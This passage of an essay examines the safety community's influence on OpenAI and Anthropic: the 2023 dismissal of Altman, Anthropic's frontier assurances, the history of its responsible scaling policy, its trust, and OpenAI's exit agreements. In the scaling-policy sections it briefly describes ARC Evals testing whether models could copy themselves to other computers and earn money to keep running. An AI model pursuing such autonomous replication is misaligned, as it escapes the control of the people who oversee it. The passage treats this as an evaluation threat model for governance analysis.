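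After some discussion, the three directors from outside the company (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to stop the discussions. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

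Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. In one section of the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to her about a safety review. Altman had supposedly told her that the company's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that examined new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati stood by this account when questioned under oath and said that Altman had not been telling the truth.

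Other complaints were about old office politics. Altman had allegedly turned Murati and Daniela Amodei against each other, and had failed to give Daniela's brother Dario a clear answer when Dario wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Dario's terms were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. A memo written on Anthropic's behalf would be unlikely to include that complaint.

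The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever did not speak to the company lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Murati told him a damaging claim about Altman's previous job that she had heard from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive or anyone else. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He added that he had believed Murati completely and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

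The directors had some first-hand experience. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. At the trial, a former director who had voted for the dismissal told jurors about a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Altman mostly answered such accusations by asking to see the specific testimony or saying he was unaware of them. The argument about his honesty has continued for years after the crisis, and in April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of it.

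Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI, a stake he put at about $7 billion during the trial, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more believable because it went against his own interest. His unflattering memories of Toner and Anthropic may be accurate, but they deserve more caution because they suited OpenAI's lawyers.

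### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced on 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned from the company. Lopatto (2026) reports that Altman testified he had told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied it was too late to stop.

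OpenAI's executives then told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more bluntly than that. OpenAI was a non-profit with a duty to benefit humanity, and closing it could plausibly serve that purpose in some circumstances. Sutskever agreed, but he was sure that this was not such a case. For several hundred employees who had just lost their chief executive without an explanation, it was probably about the worst thing a director could have said.

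That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. They were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He was very unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner confirmed at the trial that the board had also discussed making Dario chief executive of OpenAI, which she called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Lopatto 2026).

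Meanwhile, Murati had started working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. When he asked in the small hours how things were going, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", a message later shown to the jury (Fortune, 2026). She had wanted Altman to stay and feared the company would collapse, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner complained in her deposition that Murati had no interest in telling her team how her conversations had contributed to the dismissal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

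The board replaced Murati on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch and had publicly favoured slowing AI development. By then Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, was openly backing Altman (Fortune, 2024), and it announced that it had hired him and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. The signatories said Microsoft had assured them of jobs if they followed Altman. Sutskever also signed. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

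Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, even though he worked among them every day. Toner and McCauley's distance from the office therefore does not fully explain why the board misjudged the employees so badly.

Many employees liked Altman, and they also had a lot of money at stake. They had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal was unlikely to survive if most of the staff left for Microsoft. Employees had both personal and financial reasons to support Altman, so the letter can't show which mattered more. The directors gave them almost no reason to oppose him, since they didn't publish the memo or describe a single lie.

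### A plot, a loss of trust or a dispute about safety

People have explained Altman's dismissal as a plan by effective altruists, as a loss of trust in him driven by his senior colleagues, and as a dispute about safety. Each explanation would lead us to expect different evidence.

| What happened | If effective altruists planned it | If senior colleagues lost trust | If it was about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
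| Sutskever considered removal for a year and then approached Toner | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Murati supplied most of the screenshots | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| Murati says Altman misled her about a safety review | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| The board had no permanent successor ready | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Directors favoured exploring a merger with Anthropic | Likely | Possible | Likely |
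| A later review found no concern about product safety behind the decision | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |

Some evidence supports the idea of a plan by effective altruists. Two of the four votes came from people with ties to the movement. Within about two days of the dismissal, the board had talked to Anthropic and appointed someone who wanted AI development to slow down. OpenAI's lawyer also led Sutskever through a chain of connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to his wife, Daniela Amodei, at Anthropic.

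The chain of connections is real, but it only shows who knew whom. If the purpose had been to give OpenAI to Anthropic, the planners would presumably have looked into the practical obstacles before they fired anyone. The talks look more like a desperate attempt by directors whose staff had turned on them. The claim that effective altruists planned the firing also has to account for why Sutskever started it, why D'Angelo probably asked for the memo and why Murati supplied the memo's material. None of the three is known as an effective altruist. Perhaps Toner and McCauley had long wanted Altman gone and took their chance when Sutskever acted, but that would only show that they voted willingly, not that they had plotted to remove him.

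Some evidence suggests that the crisis involved a dispute about safety. Murati's account of the deployment safety board concerns the kind of check that safety researchers want labs to keep. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified about the board's concern over the release of ChatGPT.

The main contrary evidence comes from a review by the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board had acted within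 its discretion but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The conclusion that safety was never the issue was convenient for OpenAI, which sells AI products. The review was overseen by a committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had both joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back (OpenAI, 2023). The full report was not released at the time (OODA Loop, 2024) and still has not been, so nobody outside can check how WilmerHale distinguished concerns about safety from concerns about honesty.

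But people with less reason to protect OpenAI have described the crisis in much the same way. Murati, who runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". Shear, whom the board had chosen, said publicly that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Toner's account of a pattern of dishonesty is close to WilmerHale's.

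Loss of trust is therefore the best explanation, and concern about safety probably helped turn it into a dismissal. The directors of an ordinary software company might have tolerated a chief executive who told different people different things. But OpenAI's directors thought they were supervising the development of a potentially catastrophic technology, and they depended on Altman to tell them what was happening, so a lie about a safety review would matter more to them. The community's ideas most plausibly affected the outcome in this way, through two directors who already held them.

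### What outsiders did

No message from before 17 November has surfaced in which a Berkeley researcher or Karnofsky urged a director to act, though one would have helped OpenAI's lawyers. When they asked Sutskever whether anyone on the board had heard from Anthropic that month, he said he had heard speculation but nothing definitive. He then described the merger talks, which began after Altman's removal.

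The lack of such a message is stronger evidence here than in most cases, because a lawsuit exposed private memos and texts. It still isn't conclusive, since Sutskever used disappearing email and others may have been just as careful. WilmerHale also interviewed people who had advised the old board, but OpenAI did not name them or describe their advice. The verdict on the safety community's part in the dismissal is *no influence shown*.

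Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, so its pressure to reverse Altman's firing counts as informal influence, though of a very different kind from a friend's advice. In one text to Murati, Altman said that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo that his proposed board arrangement wouldn't work. Nadella wanted Altman back in charge, and on 21 November the board agreed to reinstate him. Microsoft's influence at least contributed to the reversal, because its job offers meant that employees could carry out their threat to leave immediately. The employees might have succeeded without Microsoft, since OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff.

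Microsoft did more than any other outsider to change OpenAI's decision that week, although it is based near Seattle, a day's drive away. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and offered jobs to all of its employees.

The close relationships that mattered in the crisis were between colleagues at OpenAI. Sutskever and Murati based the case against Altman on what they had seen and heard while working with him, and other colleagues brought him back. Toner and McCauley took part in the decision largely through calls and emails, so their role did not depend on living near Berkeley.

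### What the community lost

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them, stayed on with Taylor and Summers. In March 2024 OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer, and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The three new members had long experience of running or advising large organisations, and none came from the safety community. For the first time since Karnofsky joined in 2017, the board had no member who could reasonably be counted as part of that community. This has since changed, as Paul Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

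OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report wrongdoing. A hotline might have helped Murati in 2023. It is less useful to people outside the company, who had lost the directors most likely to listen to them.

The damage to trust is harder to measure. People at OpenAI who had thought of effective altruists as earnest worriers could now also see them as a group whose members had fired Altman, refused to explain why, and considered handing the company to a competitor. That account blames two effective altruists and leaves out Sutskever and Murati, who did most of the work of removing Altman. But it is easy to remember, and OpenAI's lawyers were still asking questions along those lines two years later. Effective altruists also grew suspicious of OpenAI, and several of the company's own safety researchers resigned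 in 2024.

The crisis also made a board seat less valuable to people who cared about safety, who had seen it as a way to stop a lab if necessary. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, as WilmerHale confirmed, but they could not make 800 people work for someone else. A future board that wants to halt a dangerous project will also face employees who hold shares and can easily move to competitors. It would at least need to give them its reasons within days, with evidence they could check.

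In 2024, Toner and McCauley argued publicly that AI companies could not be relied on to govern themselves while under pressure to make money, and that governments should regulate them.

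## Anthropic's promises to the safety community

The safety community's goodwill towards Anthropic rested partly on two promises. A few people who spoke privately with Dario Amodei understood that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capability, meaning the best that any publicly available model can do. Anthropic never wrote this down, and its staff deny that it was a promise. In September 2023 the company promised in writing to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. In March 2024 it released a model that it described as leading the frontier, and in February 2026 it withdrew the written pledge.

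### The assurance about the frontier

The best-known account comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. According to the 2024 forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The post describes this as the company's general attitude in about 2022 but says it was never a hard public commitment.

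Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* that he came away thinking Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to raise the standard first. A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had formed the same impression.

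These accounts agree closely, which gives them some credibility, but they are not fully independent. Gwern gave his account after Moskovitz, so he already knew what Moskovitz remembered. Nobody has published a note or message from any of the conversations. Both men also describe an impression, which a listener can form without anyone having promised anything.

Anthropic's public statements from the time suggest caution but contain no such commitment. In March 2022 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than other companies, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best available. A year later the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude once its gap with the best public models had narrowed. Its early releases fit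 this approach, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

Investors seem to have heard something else. In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." Gwern argued that this didn't contradict what he had heard, because a company could keep its best model in-house, sell the second-best, and deter new competitors because everyone knew it could release something better at any time. Another commenter doubted that investors would put in billions of dollars after hearing that Anthropic would never sell a substantially better product than its main rival. Investors probably didn't hear that, which would mean Amodei stressed different parts of his plan to different audiences.

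### The release of Claude 3

Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024 and wrote that its largest version, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence." The company also argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Readers on LessWrong immediately asked what had happened to the plan to stay behind the frontier.

Whether Opus advanced the frontier was debatable. Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer model. One LessWrong user ran both models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. But people who used Opus for their own work often preferred it. Understanding AI's *Claude 3*, an independent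 review, called Opus "the real deal" after Google's rival model had disappointed.

A commenter in the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By the commenter's account, Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it was released. Anthropic did not argue, as a defender could have, that it had kept its word because Opus hadn't "meaningfully" advanced anything.

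Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who once worked at MIRI, also rejected the idea that Anthropic had broken a promise. When he was deciding whether to join, he never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He understood its strategy as a vaguer one that involved thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Hubinger was an employee defending his company, but his account is first-hand and shows that at least one person from the same community heard no promise.

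Another LessWrong user raised the matter with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. Some of them said that staying behind had been the company's practical priority for a while but never an explicit policy. The group agreed that Moskovitz's belief was "kinda weird" and moved on. The user later regretted letting the matter drop. Living near lab employees let this outsider question them in person, as advocates of moving to the Bay promise. But accusing people of bad faith over drinks is awkward, and nothing came of the conversation.

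The user later set out several explanations, from listeners reading too much into what Amodei said to an outright lie. The most likely explanation is somewhere in between, though some critics judge him more harshly. Amodei probably described what Anthropic intended in 2022, before ChatGPT started a commercial race, and his listeners mistook a plan for a lasting commitment. Even then, Anthropic had reason to know that people believed it had made a commitment, because some of them were its investors, and it did not correct them. One commenter who otherwise defended the company agreed that it had benefited from this belief among effective altruists, some of whom were deciding whether to work there.

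Outsiders could do very little in response. When asked whether he would keep sharing technical ideas with Anthropic, Gwern replied that the company had little need of them but that he would probably stop for a while.

There is no evidence that Anthropic held back its early models because an outsider asked it to. The verdict is *no influence shown*. The assurance affected the community's opinion of Anthropic more than it affected Anthropic's actions.

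### A written policy from Berkeley

After Claude 3 launched, some readers went back to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and found that it already allowed the company to advance as fast as it liked, provided that its safeguards kept up. One commenter complained that this was an important change of position and that Anthropic had never announced it as one.

The idea for such a policy came from outside the company. Paul Christiano, who had once shared a house with Amodei, founded the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley after leaving OpenAI. One of its teams, ARC Evals, tested whether AI models could act on their own in dangerous ways, for example by copying themselves to other computers and earning money to keep running. The team also worked out what a lab should commit to doing if a model passed such tests. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led ARC Evals, which became the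 independent organisation METR at the end of 2023.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its general explanation of the idea, so Anthropic can't have learned of the idea from that post. In the material it released with the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on testing for autonomous abilities, and credited it with originating the broader framework that inspired Anthropic's approach.

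This acknowledgement was specific, and it matches the policy. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability that ARC Evals specialised in testing. That threshold is the part of the policy easiest to trace to outsiders, and it was among the first to be weakened. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that the abilities the threshold first described did not call for stricter safeguards.

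Anthropic also had its own reasons for wanting a policy. Anthropic (2026) says it originally hoped the policy would make its growing staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It hoped that competitors would copy the policy, in what it calls a "race to the top", and that governments would eventually turn such policies into law. Publishing a policy also reassured the safety community and politicians who were considering regulating the industry.

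The verdict on the 2023 policy is *contributory*. Anthropic would probably have written some kind of safety policy without ARC Evals, but the outsiders supplied its basic design and some of its tests. The evidence of influence is better here than for any of the shared offices. It is harder to say how much that influence depended on physical proximity. Christiano had worked with several of Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, and ARC Evals had tested one of Anthropic's models, so they already had good reasons to talk and could have done so from different cities.

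### How a threshold works

A responsible scaling policy commits a lab to precautions before any model needs them. Committing early is supposed to stop managers from persuading themselves, as a launch date approaches, that the precautions are unnecessary.

For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon. If Anthropic's tests show that a model has this ability, or can't rule it out, the company must apply stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. They also include better security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

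*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that under the original policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It says that having to comply pushed it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, at a reasonable cost to the company. Anthropic is judging its own policy here, but the claim concerns a specific piece of work. The classifiers are also the clearest case in which a promise that outsiders helped design seems to have changed what Anthropic built.

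About a week before it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that its security no longer had to withstand theft by employees who already had access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has collaborated with the company, thought this might significantly reduce the required security. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the change, since it is very hard to stop insiders from stealing things they work with every day, but a requirement doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can rewrite it just before it applies.

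Anthropic had also removed other commitments with little notice. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. It dropped the first commitment from later versions of the policy without mentioning this in the list of changes. It dropped the second in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in the following version.

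The tests were less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

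### From Anthropic to Seoul

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both set out dangerous capabilities to test for and precautions to take. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged the two companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", though DeepMind's came eight months after the policy.

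Anthropic may well have influenced DeepMind and OpenAI, but so may several others. ARC Evals recommended responsible scaling policies to every lab. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and its own guidance included responsible scaling among the suggested practices. Christiano was on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce that year. If the safety community influenced DeepMind and OpenAI, it may have done so partly through British officials, who could make requests of the companies that researchers could not.

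In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, held in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

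An idea that a small Berkeley team had helped design reached companies in Beijing and Abu Dhabi in about eight months, but governments brought the companies together, and most of the signatories had no particular connection to the Bay Area community. Being near the labs may have helped ARC Evals get its first policy adopted, but it can't explain how far the idea spread afterwards.

Lawmakers later adopted part of the idea. Both GovAI and Anthropic connect the policies with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for AI. The largest developers must now write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This gives the idea some formal power, though publishing a framework is a much weaker requirement than pausing.

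Some campaigners thought the policies had done harm from the beginning. In 2023 they complained that people who privately wanted AI progress to stop were publicly endorsing responsible scaling because it seemed more acceptable. One essay accused Amodei of using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme. If the campaigners were right, Anthropic gained more influence over the community's demands than the community did over Anthropic. They could not show how many people would otherwise have called for a halt, but compromising with a friendly company does make it harder to ask that company for more.

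### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The company gave three main reasons. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security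 agencies.

Its central argument is that if a careful lab pauses while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful lab loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* repeated the remark.

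Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what other companies do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Earlier policy if safeguards were inadequate | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
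| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| Some competitors are close behind and careless | Pause | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic is therefore free to continue in the situation that worried people most, a race in which another lab is being reckless. The pledge mattered chiefly for that case, which Anthropic has removed from it. A lab has little reason to cut corners if it has no serious rivals, and less reason than usual if its rivals are all careful.

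The earlier pledge was never absolute. Anthropic could amend the policy at any time, and previous versions already allowed it to relax the safeguards if a competitor created the same danger first. The argument about competition is also serious, because a pause by one lab might achieve little if others released equally dangerous models a few weeks later. But Anthropic understood this in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway and received credit for the promise. In the new policy, it says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to stop while others continued.

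Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic's position therefore seems to have moved towards its competitors' and away from that of the outsiders who helped design the policy.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release a model whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. But he gave the company credit for admitting this, which he thought showed more integrity than silently breaking a commitment later or changing the policy just before a release. Other critics had expected something like this. An essay written before version 3 had argued that such policies would last only as long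 as a company's leaders found them convenient.

Anthropic's employees were supposed to make the policy harder to drop. One who joined in 2021 had said that a severe or wilful violation would be a reason to quit. After version 3.0 came out, another LessWrong user asked what could count as a violation if this didn't. Strictly speaking, Anthropic violated nothing, because it followed its procedure for changing the policy, and it could give the same answer about any future change.

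In place of the pledge it dropped, Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals against which it will grade itself. It describes these goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed on 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0.

### Promoters who changed sides

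Holden Karnofsky is the clearest example of someone who promoted these policies from outside and later worked on one at a lab. He argued for them publicly in 2023, while at Open Philanthropy, and had been at Anthropic for more than a year when version 3.0 of its scaling policy appeared. Since the policy was part of his job, he very probably contributed to the rewrite.

He had doubts about pausing alone before he joined Anthropic. In October 2023 he wrote that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but that he was much less sure about a pause by only some developers. Anthropic gave a similar argument in 2026. His views may have hardened at the company, where his wife is president and he owns shares, but his 2023 writing doesn't give much support to the idea that Anthropic hired an advocate of the pledge and changed his mind.

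He worked on the rewrite as an employee, so his work was not outside influence. There is no record of an outsider persuading Anthropic to drop the pledge, and the outsiders who had valued it most were unhappy with the change. The verdict on the rewrite is *no influence shown*.

Outsiders had more success with a smaller matter, Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said publicly that Anthropic had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. OpenAI had been criticised for similar agreements two months earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had recognised a conflict with its mission, had recently been removing these terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed was free to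 say so, and that some of the agreements had been unclear on this point. Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to say that he had signed it.

The scaling policy now includes a promise that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing that the clause exists. Anthropic says it had begun to change its agreements before Habryka spoke, and the scandal at OpenAI had given it a strong reason to. His statement still drew a public assurance from a co-founder, so his influence was *contributory*. Living in Berkeley presumably helped Habryka learn of the agreements through people he knew, but he got his answer by writing about them publicly.

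### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, could in principle hold the company to its promises. The trust was to gain the power to appoint more of Anthropic's board in stages, until it could appoint a majority. Anthropic described this arrangement publicly in September 2023, on the same day it published its scaling policy.

The first five trustees all had connections to effective altruism or the causes it supports:

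- Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center.
- Zach Robinson led the American branch of Effective Ventures, the charity on whose board Tasha McCauley had served.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell.
- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a global health charity that GiveWell has long recommended or funded.
- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had founded the Georgetown research centre where Helen Toner worked.

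Christiano was therefore advising labs to adopt scaling policies while he was a trustee of the first lab to adopt one. He was an outsider by the usual definition, since he was neither an employee nor a director of Anthropic, but he knew the company well. He was the only one of the five trustees who did technical research on AI safety, and he left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government's AI safety institute. Matheny had left a few months earlier. In 2025 the trustees appointed Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington.

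The trust's choices for the board have not come from the safety community either. They include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and one critic found no sign that he had taken much interest in catastrophic risk from AI. Hastings has run a large public company, which Anthropic was about to become. OpenAI made similar choices after its board crisis.

Critics on LessWrong have argued that the trust's legal power means little in practice because Anthropic's executives so heavily influence whom it appoints. They cite how long it took to fill the first seats. An Anthropic employee replied that the trust had no deadline and that taking a few months to find the right person was reasonable. Neither side could cite a case in which the trustees and executives wanted different directors, so they mostly disagree about what the lack of conflict means.

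Anthropic's board must consult the trust before changing the scaling policy but doesn't need its consent, so the trustees could not have vetoed version 3.0 under this procedure. But if Anthropic wants to go ahead with risky models and its case depends heavily on other companies creating similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves. The trust therefore has formal power over decisions based largely on the same argument that Anthropic used to drop its pledge.

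The trust has kept its power over the board since Anthropic went public, so in theory the trustees could still replace directors who ignored the company's safety commitments. They would face the same difficulty that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, but Anthropic's staff is several times as large and can now sell their shares.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. When Anthropic first described it, the company said that a large enough majority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, but did not say how large. The founders control just over half the votes on most matters. If the provision still applies and their votes count towards it, outside investors could not change the trust without the founders' support, but the trust would offer less protection against the founders themselves.

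The new policy also requires Anthropic to use outside reviewers, but only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. (In September 2026 it separately promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent testers with continuing access to its models and staff.) Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. A similar rule at OpenAI in 2017 would have barred Karnofsky from reviewing the company, because he was about to join its board.

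## OpenAI's former employees as public critics, 2024–2025

Two months before Oliver Habryka complained about Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements, OpenAI faced a much bigger dispute over its own. A researcher who had just resigned and a journalist with leaked documents got the company to give up the five-year-old policy in under a week. The following year, former employees joined a campaign against OpenAI's plan to end its non-profit's control of the business, and OpenAI changed that plan too. These former employees knew things about the company that other outsiders in the Bay Area did not.

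### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests in stages, and employees generally regard vested equity as pay they have already earned. But departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested equity. By signing, they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise.

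A company that wants a promise like this usually offers extra severance pay in return. If someone leaving with $2 million of vested equity refuses an extra $50,000 for their silence, they lose only the $50,000. OpenAI instead made the promise a condition of keeping equity people already had, so refusing could cost this person the whole $2 million.

Kelsey Piper's second report on the agreements, for Vox, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how the company pressured employees to sign. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another employee refused the first version and found a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity but told him he would not be able to sell it.

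That second threat was nearly as serious. OpenAI shares did not trade on a stock market, so employees who wanted to sell had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. Someone shut out of every tender offer would own shares worth millions on paper but might never be able to sell them.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He says that in 2023 he told Sam Altman the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AI smarter than people.

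Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later. Time reported that the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, and he was a bit scared of media attention. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could not reveal technical secrets.

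simeon_c suggested that safety funders should reward him. Others preferred to pay for a lawsuit, since a court might well reject OpenAI's threat. One commenter thought Kokotajlo must be talking about unvested equity, which people lose simply by quitting, and later added a correction. Another had asked former OpenAI staff about their agreements and concluded from how they behaved that the terms must be very restrictive. Knowing these people was enough to make someone suspicious. But a promise to keep an agreement secret applies at a dinner in Berkeley too, and OpenAI had kept this one out of the news for about five years.

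### Six days in May

Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, and had interviewed two of OpenAI's founders in 2019. Her first report came out the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety research, resigned.

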